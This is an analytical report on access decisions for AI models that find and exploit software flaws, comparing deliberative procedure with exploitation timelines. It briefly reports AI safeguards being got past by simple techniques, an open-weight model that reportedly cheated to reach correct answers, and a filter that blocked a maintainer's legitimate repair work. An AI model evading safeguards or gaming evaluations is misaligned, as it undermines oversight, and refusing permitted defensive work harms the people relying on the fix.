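# Deliberative procedure and the short timelines of vulnerability exploitation

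## What is being decided, and why do speed and procedure conflict?

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. During 2026 the developers of the strongest such models restricted these abilities and chose, sometimes with a government involved, which organisations could use them for defence. An access decision grants, limits, refuses or withdraws a party's use of such a model. It resembles a licensing decision because it controls access to something both valuable and dangerous. Public authorities usually make licensing decisions after consultation, with written reasons and a right of appeal. This process often takes months, but attackers can start exploiting a newly published flaw within days, sometimes hours.

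### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and exploitation is the use of an exploit against real systems.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how a software flaw usually goes from discovery to publication. The finder first reports it to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), either directly, through a coordinating body, or through a bug bounty programme that pays for valid reports. The vendor then usually has a set time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before the finder publishes the details. One of the bodies in the international CVE system assigns the flaw a number and publishes a record of it, usually alongside the fix.

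In late 2025, a severe vulnerability in React, a widely used open-source toolkit for building websites, went through all of this in less than a week. On 29 November a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported that someone without a login could make a React server run their code by sending it a specially built request. According to React's (2025) timeline, security researchers at Meta confirmed the flaw the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team then worked privately with hosting companies and other open-source projects to test the fix and put temporary protections in place. This was in effect a short disclosure embargo, a period in which only chosen parties know of a vulnerability while a fix is being prepared. On 3 December the team released the fix and disclosed the flaw together, with the highest possible severity score.

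Announcing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders, and a fix protects only those who have installed it. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* recorded attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of the announcement. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that a working exploit was public by the afternoon of 4 December. The next morning, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV).

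*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency coordination centre, reconstructs the attacks on one server. On the afternoon of 5 December an intruder installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Over the next two days other intruders added backdoors, and the logs contain suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses. The operator learned of the intrusions only late on 7 December, when a user reported that someone had defaced the site with a warning, in four languages, to install the fix.

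Installation is often the slowest stage. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an essay on AI and hacking, puts the customary lag between a fix and its installation at weeks to months. Researchers measure the attackers' side of the race as time to exploit: the days from a fix, or in some studies from public disclosure, to the first known exploitation. The figure is negative when exploitation came first. A vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, or before the public knows of it, is a zero-day. (Anthropic, whose model comes up below, uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about.)

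Secrecy can also fail before the planned date. Linux networking developers customarily post a fix publicly but tell only a closed list of engineers why it matters. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026 in which an outsider saw such a fix, understood its security implications and made them public.

### One capability, two uses

Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, is one of the strongest AI models. According to Mosk, when it is given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. A defender needs the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and to check that the fix works, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break in.

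A developer also can't easily remove a model's dangerous skills. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking. Its programme page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, attributes the skill to general ability with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find that software's weak points. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls the resulting choice the dual-use dilemma. If every user must get the same model, the developer either releases it and accepts the misuse or withholds it and loses the benefits. Training a separate model for each class of user would be ideal but costs too much. The paper tests a cheaper way of isolating dangerous skills inside one model, but only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

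The remaining option is to control who uses the model and for what. Filters that block dangerous requests help, but in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. In May, Google had already described the first known attackers to find and exploit a zero-day with the help of AI (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

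### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It would instead give the model to selected defenders, so that they had a head start on repairing their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects; and Anthropic itself. Over 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

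Governments, intelligence agencies and banks were soon courting Anthropic to join, according to the security newsletter Risky Bulletin. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the organisations were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before joining.

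Access to the model appears to have made a considerable difference. Mosk compared firms that had it with Chinese technology firms that could not get it, and found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic picked the firms that got access and Chinese firms disclose under different rules, but Mosk found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the model became available.

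### Four kinds of access decision

Granting access is the most visible kind of decision, and developers do it differently. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts Glasswing's small, closed group with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies applicants' identities and has grown to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A mistaken grant is hard to undo because nobody can take back an exploit that a model has already written. Each new member also adds another way for access to leak. Just Security notes that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

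Setting a level means deciding how much of the capability a party gets. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access, and OpenAI reserves its more permissive options for those it invites. An error in the level is harder to notice than an outright refusal of access, because a hospital's security team may have an account and still find that the model won't do the one task it needs.

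Organisations are often refused access without receiving a written decision that they could contest. Anthropic's terms already excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control before Glasswing existed. Mosk reports that independent researchers, who search other companies' software for bounties, also received no access to Mythos Preview.

Withdrawing access takes away something a party may already depend on, possibly while that party is repairing a flaw. The decision may come from a government rather than the developer. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

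### What a deliberative procedure contains

A procedural safeguard is a step that helps prevent wrong or arbitrary decisions. Courts and public agencies have long used the following safeguards, each of which takes time.

- Notice means telling a party that a decision is coming and what it rests on. It guards against reliance on facts that the party could have corrected, and the party needs time to reply.
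- In a consultation the decision-maker asks outsiders for comments before settling a rule or a choice. It brings out effects that insiders overlooked, but people must study the proposal and write answers, and then somebody must read them.
- Published criteria guard against selection by acquaintance or whim, because anyone can compare the outcome with the rule. Drafting them is slow when the capability is new and nobody yet knows which uses matter most.
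- Reasons connect the facts of a case to the criteria. Having to write them down exposes decisions that have no good ground, and takes work in every single case.
- A hearing gives the party a chance to present evidence and answer doubts. It guards against misjudging who the party is or what it intends, and both sides have to prepare.
- An impartial decider, with no stake in the outcome, guards against favouritism. Finding one takes time, since the person must also understand the technology and be fit to hear its secrets.
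- An appeal puts the decision before someone else who can reverse it. This catches the first decider's mistakes by repeating part of the work.
- Later review is a hearing, appeal or audit held after a decision has taken effect. It can find errors that nobody saw at the time, including patterns across many cases. The first decision need not wait for it, but a mistake stands until the review ends.

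Accuracy is only part of the purpose. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge power by whether it follows rules they recognise, gives reasons they can understand, and offers "a credible second look". They may reject a correct decision that lacks these. His main examples are social media and search engines, but in an access decision, too, a private company distributes something on which the public's safety depends.

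In Abiri's account, procedure also has a limit, because a company can apply its own rules fairly and still have no good answer to why it should be the one deciding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic's implicit answer is that Anthropic decides. Just Security reports that European governments asked why a private American firm was making choices that so affected their national security.

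### The conflict

If a month's consultation had opened on the day of Davidson's report, it would have closed more than three weeks after the break-ins in Japan. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because one access decision covers many vulnerabilities and can be made before any particular one appears. Still, the applicant has to search its code with weaker tools during each week of deliberation, and if Mosk's estimates are even roughly right, the difference is large. Those who bear the risk of delay include everyone who relies on the applicant's software, most of whom will never know that an application was pending.

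Deciding quickly can also harm the organisations left out. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, thinks it sensible to start with the largest vendors, since models perform best on widely used software and these firms can fix it first. But he thinks the model will probably be least able to find flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software without expert help. Just Security points to schools, hospitals and utilities that can afford neither advanced defences nor the replacement of old systems. A developer choosing quickly will tend to choose organisations it already knows. Three of the Glasswing launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They would belong on almost any list of critical software makers, so this does not prove favouritism. But without detailed criteria and reasons,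 neither outsiders nor the organisations left off the list can tell whether a choice was sound or merely convenient.

A case from August 2026 combines both dangers. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for a flaw in one of its web libraries. In his account, quoted by Willison (2026), his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes. This is one maintainer's observation, and probes are not break-ins. He says that releasing such a fix within a week or two would normally be reasonable. He had also tried to examine the flaw with Anthropic's Fable. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Fable's security block stopped him, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description. The block immediately denied access, without a hearing, to the person responsible for the repair,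 and even a one-day appeal would have taken longer than the ten minutes he had.

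## How soon are vulnerabilities exploited?

The ten minutes between Madhavapeddy's fix and the first probes are a single observation. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, has averaged the time to exploitation across many cases for each period since 2018, and that average has fallen steeply.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
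| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the one for 2023 from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes that exploitation now routinely begins before a fix exists. But the average covers a small and unusual group of flaws, so this may not hold for vulnerabilities in general. If it did, cutting a procedure from months to days would achieve little, because the attack would still come first. Two studies from November 2026 measured different things and got very different numbers.

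### What Mandiant's average measures

Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the release of the fix and takes the mean. Its sample contains only flaws that it has evidence were exploited, of which there were 138 for 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary of the study for Google's security forum, reports that attackers first used 97 of them before a fix was available and 41 afterwards. Kutscher's announcement gives no sample size for the 2025 estimate.

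Recorded dates of first exploitation tend to be late. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an earlier Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, used the first exploitation reported with a specific date. Victims often publish no date, and some attacks go unnoticed for a while, so exploitation probably began before the recorded dates. Correcting for this would lower the mean further.

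The reason the mean fell is less clear. In the 2018–2019 sample, attackers used 58% of the flaws before a fix existed, and the share is still more than half today. The median time to exploit in that sample was therefore below zero, even though Mandiant's mean for the same years was 63 days.

Attackers also don't seem to have become much faster in the first weeks after a fix. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first exploited 42% of the flaws in their study after a fix was released, including 12% within a week and another 15% within a month. Of the flaws first exploited after a fix, then, about 29% were exploited within a week and 64% within a month. The corresponding shares for 2023 were 29% and 56%, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 study. Both groups are small, at about 25 and 41 flaws, so the drop from 64% to 56% means little.

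The slow cases changed more. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of such flaws, but in 2023 they took that long with only two. Mandiant's sampling may explain some of this change. The 2018–2019 sample included flaws numbered in 2010 and 2012 but first seen in attacks in 2019. A single flaw exploited eight years after its fix adds about 49 days to the mean of a sample of 60. The 2023 study included only flaws disclosed that year and was published in October 2024, so no delay in it could reach two years. Metrick and colleagues published no mean, so it is unclear how much of the 63 days came from very old flaws.

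A growing share of zero-days would also lower the mean, and that share rose from about 62% to 70% in 2023. Mandiant's researchers had ruled out a growing share as the cause of the earlier fall from 44 to 32 days, because the share had barely changed between those periods. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the mean fell because the later period lacked a few very late cases.

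### Mean and median

Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after their fixes, and a fifth flaw 60 days before its fix. The mean time to exploit is (2 + 3 + 5 + 10 − 60) / 5 = −8 days, and the median, or middle value, is 3 days.

Both numbers are correct. Installing each fix on the day of its release would have been in time for four of the five flaws, but someone who saw only the mean might think that installing fixes is pointless. If attackers had used the fifth flaw for 90 days before the fix instead of 60, the mean would drop to −14 days with the other four unchanged. Leaving out the highest and lowest values before averaging gives 3.3 days, close to the median.

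Very late cases pull the mean up. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) cite research by Householder and others on how soon exploit code becomes public, which found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. They therefore report flaws exploited before a fix separately from those exploited after it. This is more useful to a defender, because a single average would describe neither group.

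### The interval in CISA's catalogue

In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) used public records to test the claim that exploitation is getting faster. For each flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue, they counted the days from the publication of its CVE record to its listing. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the CVE record was published. Neither the median nor this share showed a trend.

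A median of 2 to 5 days is still very short for defenders, but the study disputes that the interval has kept shrinking. Mandiant's mean, by contrast, fell from 32 days to −7 over roughly the same years.

The 90-day limit makes the years comparable, because a flaw published in the spring of 2026 could not yet have entered the catalogue two years after publication. It also excludes every flaw that entered the catalogue later, so the median does not describe exploited flaws in general. Lbath and colleagues also required at least 104 days of follow-up, so their data for 2026 stop in mid-July. By then, Anthropic's partners had had Mythos Preview for about three months. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did not come out until August. It wrote exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison.

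A listing date can also fail to show a change in the attackers' speed. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, and gathering that evidence takes time. The React flaw counts as two days on this measure, although attackers were trying to exploit it within hours. It might also have counted as two days if they had needed a day and a half.

Lbath and colleagues also found no sign of acceleration in when exploit code first became public. The median gap between a flaw's record and the first public exploit code was 5 days in 2026, up from between 1 and 2 days in the previous six years. Yet demonstrations show that AI models can work faster. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of seeing the public fixes, and GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public on the day of each release. Lbath and colleagues see two possible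 explanations, but the data are not enough to tell which is right. Defenders may have kept up with more numerous and more serious flaws, or attackers may not yet use these models widely or in ways that the catalogues record.

AI does not explain the long fall in Mandiant's mean either. Most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher also does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

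Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Even if attackers exploit flaws no faster than before, a security team now has the same few days to pick the dangerous ones out of more than twice as many.

### What an exploitation date records

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected every dated, machine-readable statement they could find about 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the vulnerabilities, but a dated fix for only 590 (15.7%). None of the vulnerabilities had a published date for when the vendor received the report.

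The exploitation dates have a different weakness. Of the 3,756 dates, 2,401 are only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Another 875 come from first-hand detections, almost all by decoy systems set up to attract attacks, which record only attacks on themselves. Catalogues also add old cases in bulk. CISA's, for example, opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. In all, 1,041 of the dates fall on days of bulk additions, and the exploitation often began years earlier.

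Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for flaws exploited before a fix among the 590 that had dates for both the fix and the evidence of exploitation. They excluded 135 that had a bulk date, and could not order the events for another 89 because both fell on the same day. Of the remaining 366, the fix came first in 307, by a median of 188 days, and the evidence of exploitation came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

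The similarity between that number and Mandiant's seven days is a coincidence. The 7.6 days are a median over 59 flaws selected because evidence of exploitation came before the fix, whereas Mandiant's average also includes flaws that were fixed first. Of the 59 exploitation dates, 50 are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and 42 of the fix dates are from Red Hat, which distributes software that other projects write and may have fixed earlier. The study therefore mostly measures the time from a listing to a distributor's package. Recording exploitation too late shortens this interval and recording the fix too late lengthens it, so the true exposure could be longer or shorter.

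The study also shows how easily such statistics go wrong. In a first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code. Correcting this one mistake cut the number of flaws counted as exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

### Why the measures disagree

The main results differ by months although all of them describe exploited flaws.

| Source | Counting starts at | Counting ends at | Flaws included | Result |
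|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant, 2025 | Release of the fix | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean of about −7 days |
| Lbath and colleagues, 2022–2026 | CVE record | CISA's listing | Those listed within 90 days | Yearly medians of 2 to 5 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, all years | Public disclosure | Earliest dated evidence, mostly a listing | Those with evidence after disclosure, without bulk dates | Median of 298 days |

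The last two rows both mostly use the date a flaw was listed in a catalogue. Much of the gap between a few days and 298 days must come from the 90-day limit, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy kept flaws that were listed years after disclosure. Attackers were probably exploiting some of those flaws long before they were listed.

The measured time to exploitation also depends on when the count starts. For React, the fix, the disclosure and the CVE record came out together. According to *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), developers of other open-source projects often fix a security hole without telling users, and the official release follows later. An attacker who reads code changes can start work on the day of the fix. A count that begins at the release will then make the time to exploitation look shorter, or even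 negative, although attackers had a fix to study.

Delays in listing attacks shift results in the other direction. A catalogue that recorded every attack two days late would raise the median in the worked example from 3 days to 5.

Most importantly, every row leaves out flaws that nobody is known to exploit. The database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used holds 418,263 CVE records, and fewer than 1% of them have evidence of exploitation. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, makes a similar complaint about another public measure, whose trimmed mean and median cover 3,515 flaws, a tiny fraction of the total. Time to exploit measures how fast attackers were when they attacked, but not how likely an attack is. A measure such as the share of all disclosed flaws exploited within a month, which Mosk used for the Glasswing firms, captures both.

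### Vendors take months to fix a flaw

The pace is much slower before disclosure. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The programme gives vendors 120 days before it publishes, which probably explains some of this steadiness. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that may be due to chance because it is based on only 28 fixed cases.

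Google's Chrome team was faster. Its median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. Lbath and colleagues do not establish why, and those reports may differ from the rest in severity or quality of evidence.

All these medians cover only flaws that someone fixed. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of outside projects, who had fixed 165 of them, about 5%. Of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first, maintainers had fixed about 25%. Of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that sends reports in small numbers, 82 had been fixed. Many of Anthropic's reports were recent, so maintainers may still get to them, and the programmes examine different software. Still, flaws in many volunteer projects are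 clearly being found faster than they are fixed.

### Users take weeks or months to install the fix

Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 data breach report for the finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. This standard is strict, because an organisation that has fixed nine out of ten machines doesn't meet it, but an intruder may need only the one left unfixed. There was public evidence of attacks using these flaws, and some were subject to CISA's patching deadlines for federal agencies, so one would expect organisations to have treated them as urgent.

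Older research collected by Lbath and colleagues had similar findings. In large organisations, a fix for software on users' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Automatic updates help, but they still take weeks. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, fixes reached half of the machines in 27 days when the software updated itself silently, compared with 41 days when users had to update it by hand.

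When a tool proposed security updates to the outside code that software projects rely on, 3% of the updates broke the project's build. A failed update can cause an outage at a hospital or a power company, so it is reasonable for them to test fixes first. But 27 days is several times the 2 to 5 days in the KEV data. For flaws that attackers want, the weeks before installation add more exposure than any plausible error in the time-to-exploit figures.

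### Which flaws leave little time?

Defenders have hours or a few days to respond when a flaw affects widely used software that is reachable from the internet and is easy to exploit without a user's help. The first victims of a zero-day in such software have no time. For most other flaws, defenders have weeks or months, and the great majority are never known to be attacked.

According to Help Net Security, the three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business software running on internet-facing servers: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Such cases do great damage but are rare. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The 2025 figure is fewer than one for every 400 CVE records published that year.

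A fix remains urgent even when attacks began before its release. At least two groups used the SharePoint flaw as a zero-day, and three more began exploiting it after Microsoft had released fixes. In an older study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the number of attacks then grew by up to 100,000 times. A negative time to exploit is based on the first attack on anyone, but most organisations are not among the first targets, and for them the dangerous period often starts when the flaw is announced.

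Public exploit code speeds up attacks on some flaws. Metrick and colleagues list nine, in products such as Drupal, Oracle WebLogic and Confluence, that attackers appear to have begun exploiting within two days of the code's publication. They believe such code matters most when an attack needs no action by a user.

Defenders have more time when a flaw is harder to exploit. Help Net Security's account of the 2023 study compares two flaws with public exploits. One let attackers bypass the login check in a WordPress payment plugin, and they began using it soon after an exploit appeared, with automated attacks on many sites. The other, in Fortinet's software for remote access to company networks, was publicised immediately, but attackers had to corrupt the program's memory and get past several layers of protection, and they took much longer to exploit it.

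Publicity alone is a poor guide to whether a flaw is exploited. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023, 58% of those that received media coverage and 72% of those with public exploit code were not known to have been exploited.

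## Which deadline does an access decision face?

How soon attackers exploit a flaw matters to an access decision only if the applicant is dealing with that flaw. A hospital with intruders in its network needs an answer within hours. A software company that wants to search its own code for unknown flaws has longer, until the head start ends and attackers can widely obtain a comparable model. Withdrawing access can be urgent when someone reports a way to misuse a model, but the urgency depends on who knows the method and what else attackers can use.

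### Attacks, repairs and withdrawals

An organisation under attack can use a strong model to work out how the intruder got in, find other machines with the same flaw and write a temporary protection. After the first attackers entered the Japanese server through the React flaw, others added backdoors within two days. Model access approved on the third day would have come too late to keep them out.

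A late answer can still be useful. Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and others on flaws that attackers used before disclosure, which found that the flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after the attack was detected. An applicant facing such an attack needs an answer within hours, but one that arrives after three days may still come before the fix.

Maintainers preparing a fix have more control over their deadline. Unless attackers already know of the flaw, a request for a model's help in testing the fix can wait, because the maintainer can delay publication. Once the fix is public, attackers can use it to build an exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost of the attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's published fixes at about $1,000 of computing per release. A maintainer who wants a model's help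 in testing a published fix therefore needs it at once, and any decision about the level of access is as urgent as the task that the current level blocks.

A refusal changes nothing immediately, so the decision-maker has little reason to hurry. The applicant does have reason to hurry, because an appeal is useful only if it ends while access still gives an advantage. Until someone answers an application, the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

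The deadline for withdrawing access is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets past a model's filters. If intruders are already using it, they may produce new exploits every hour, and the developer has good reason to act before confirming the report. If only the researcher knows the prompt, the developer probably has days to confirm the report and may be able to block that one method without cutting off every user.

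What attackers can get elsewhere also matters. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model also refused none of the attack tasks set by an outside security firm, Irregular. Withdrawing a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would therefore hinder attackers little, while defenders in the middle of a repair would lose a tool they were relying on.

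### How long does the head start last?

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. The first one that anyone could download took less than three months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold back the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use it. On that schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing launched.

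A month later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, which is about many companies, but one downloadable model with weak safeguards is enough to end the head start. A decision-maker should therefore plan for the first such model, which may come well before most companies have one.

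Researchers also estimate the head start by asking how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is now. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as comparing today's best open-weight model with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. Counting back from October gives late March or April, around the launch of Mythos Preview. If that reading is right, the estimate fits the 143 days, because GLM-5.3 had already been out for about seven weeks by October. A defender should use the 143 days, since the head start ended when attackers could download the model.

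AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three simulated networks, which makes the lag about five months.

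Estimates of general ability give a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. Someone who used Raschka's number for hacking would expect the head start to end about two months before it actually does.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. In July CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. Mosk reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on CAISI's exploit-writing test, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. GLM-5.3 came out about six weeks later. Anyone who had based a timetable for reviewing applications on the July scores would have overestimated the time left.

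Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2025, AI agents had found flaws in real software, proved they were genuine and patched them without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models reached comparable autonomy in finding and proving flaws. Lbath and colleagues do not report the same for patching, the task with the least evidence. An attacker needs only to find and prove flaws, so open-weight models may become useful for attacks before they are equally useful for repairs.

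The head start may not have ended completely in August. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, although this was the firm's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this may not affect the comparison between open and closed models much, but such tests probably overstate how well any model would do on code it has never seen.

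Attacks may also lag behind capability. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Later that month a wave of critical disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", strained incident responders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes Black October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Disclosures are not attacks, however, and Lambert also sees the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working.

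### How much of the head start can a review use?

An organisation's head start begins when it gets access. Many launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. IBM, which joined on 19 May, had about 101 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most 87 days. A 30-day review would have taken about a fifth of the 143 days between the announcement and the release of the weights, but more than a third of the 87 days.

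The defender also has to fix what it finds, which often takes three to four months. A vendor that needed 100 days to fix a flaw, and had to release all its fixes by the end of August, would have had about six weeks to search its code if it joined Glasswing at launch. If it joined on 2 June, it would have missed that deadline even for a flaw found on the first day. Users would then need more weeks to install the fixes.

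Some vendors are much faster, and a fix released in September is still useful. But on these figures, even a head start of about five months leaves only days or a few weeks to review an applicant that wants to search its own code. Those who got early access to GLM-5.3 from Z.ai had a two-week head start, which is too short for almost any outside consultation.

An applicant that already has more vulnerability reports than it can handle is an exception. In June Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. A project with hundreds of reported flaws still unfixed would lose little by waiting two weeks for a model that finds more, unless it wanted the model to write the patches.

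### What Project Glasswing shows about the cost of waiting

Mosk measured how much the first members gained from early access. The study covers 13 firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) from October 2025 to September 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms excluded all of them throughout. Mosk compared how much each group's monthly disclosures changed after the launch, so lasting differences in size between the groups do not affect the result. A second comparison group, 26 large firms outside China, is more similar to the Glasswing firms, but that comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

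Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. About 23 of the additional flaws were high-impact. Flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk found no effect when repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, which suggests that the gap between the two groups doesn't simply widen every spring.

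The size of the effect depends on the comparison. It falls to about 90% if the Chinese group includes only 27 named technology firms. Against the 26 firms outside China, it is about 40% and statistically weaker. This is probably partly because that comparison covers only April and May, when the rise relative to the Chinese firms was also still small. But Chinese firms are smaller and disclose under different rules, so "more than doubled" may overstate the model's own contribution.

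Mosk also found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change in the comparison with the 26 firms outside China, so the lower share does not show a large gain in security. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. If attackers hypothetically exploited 5 of 360 flaws in one month and 5 of 800 in another, the share would drop from 1.4% to 0.6%.

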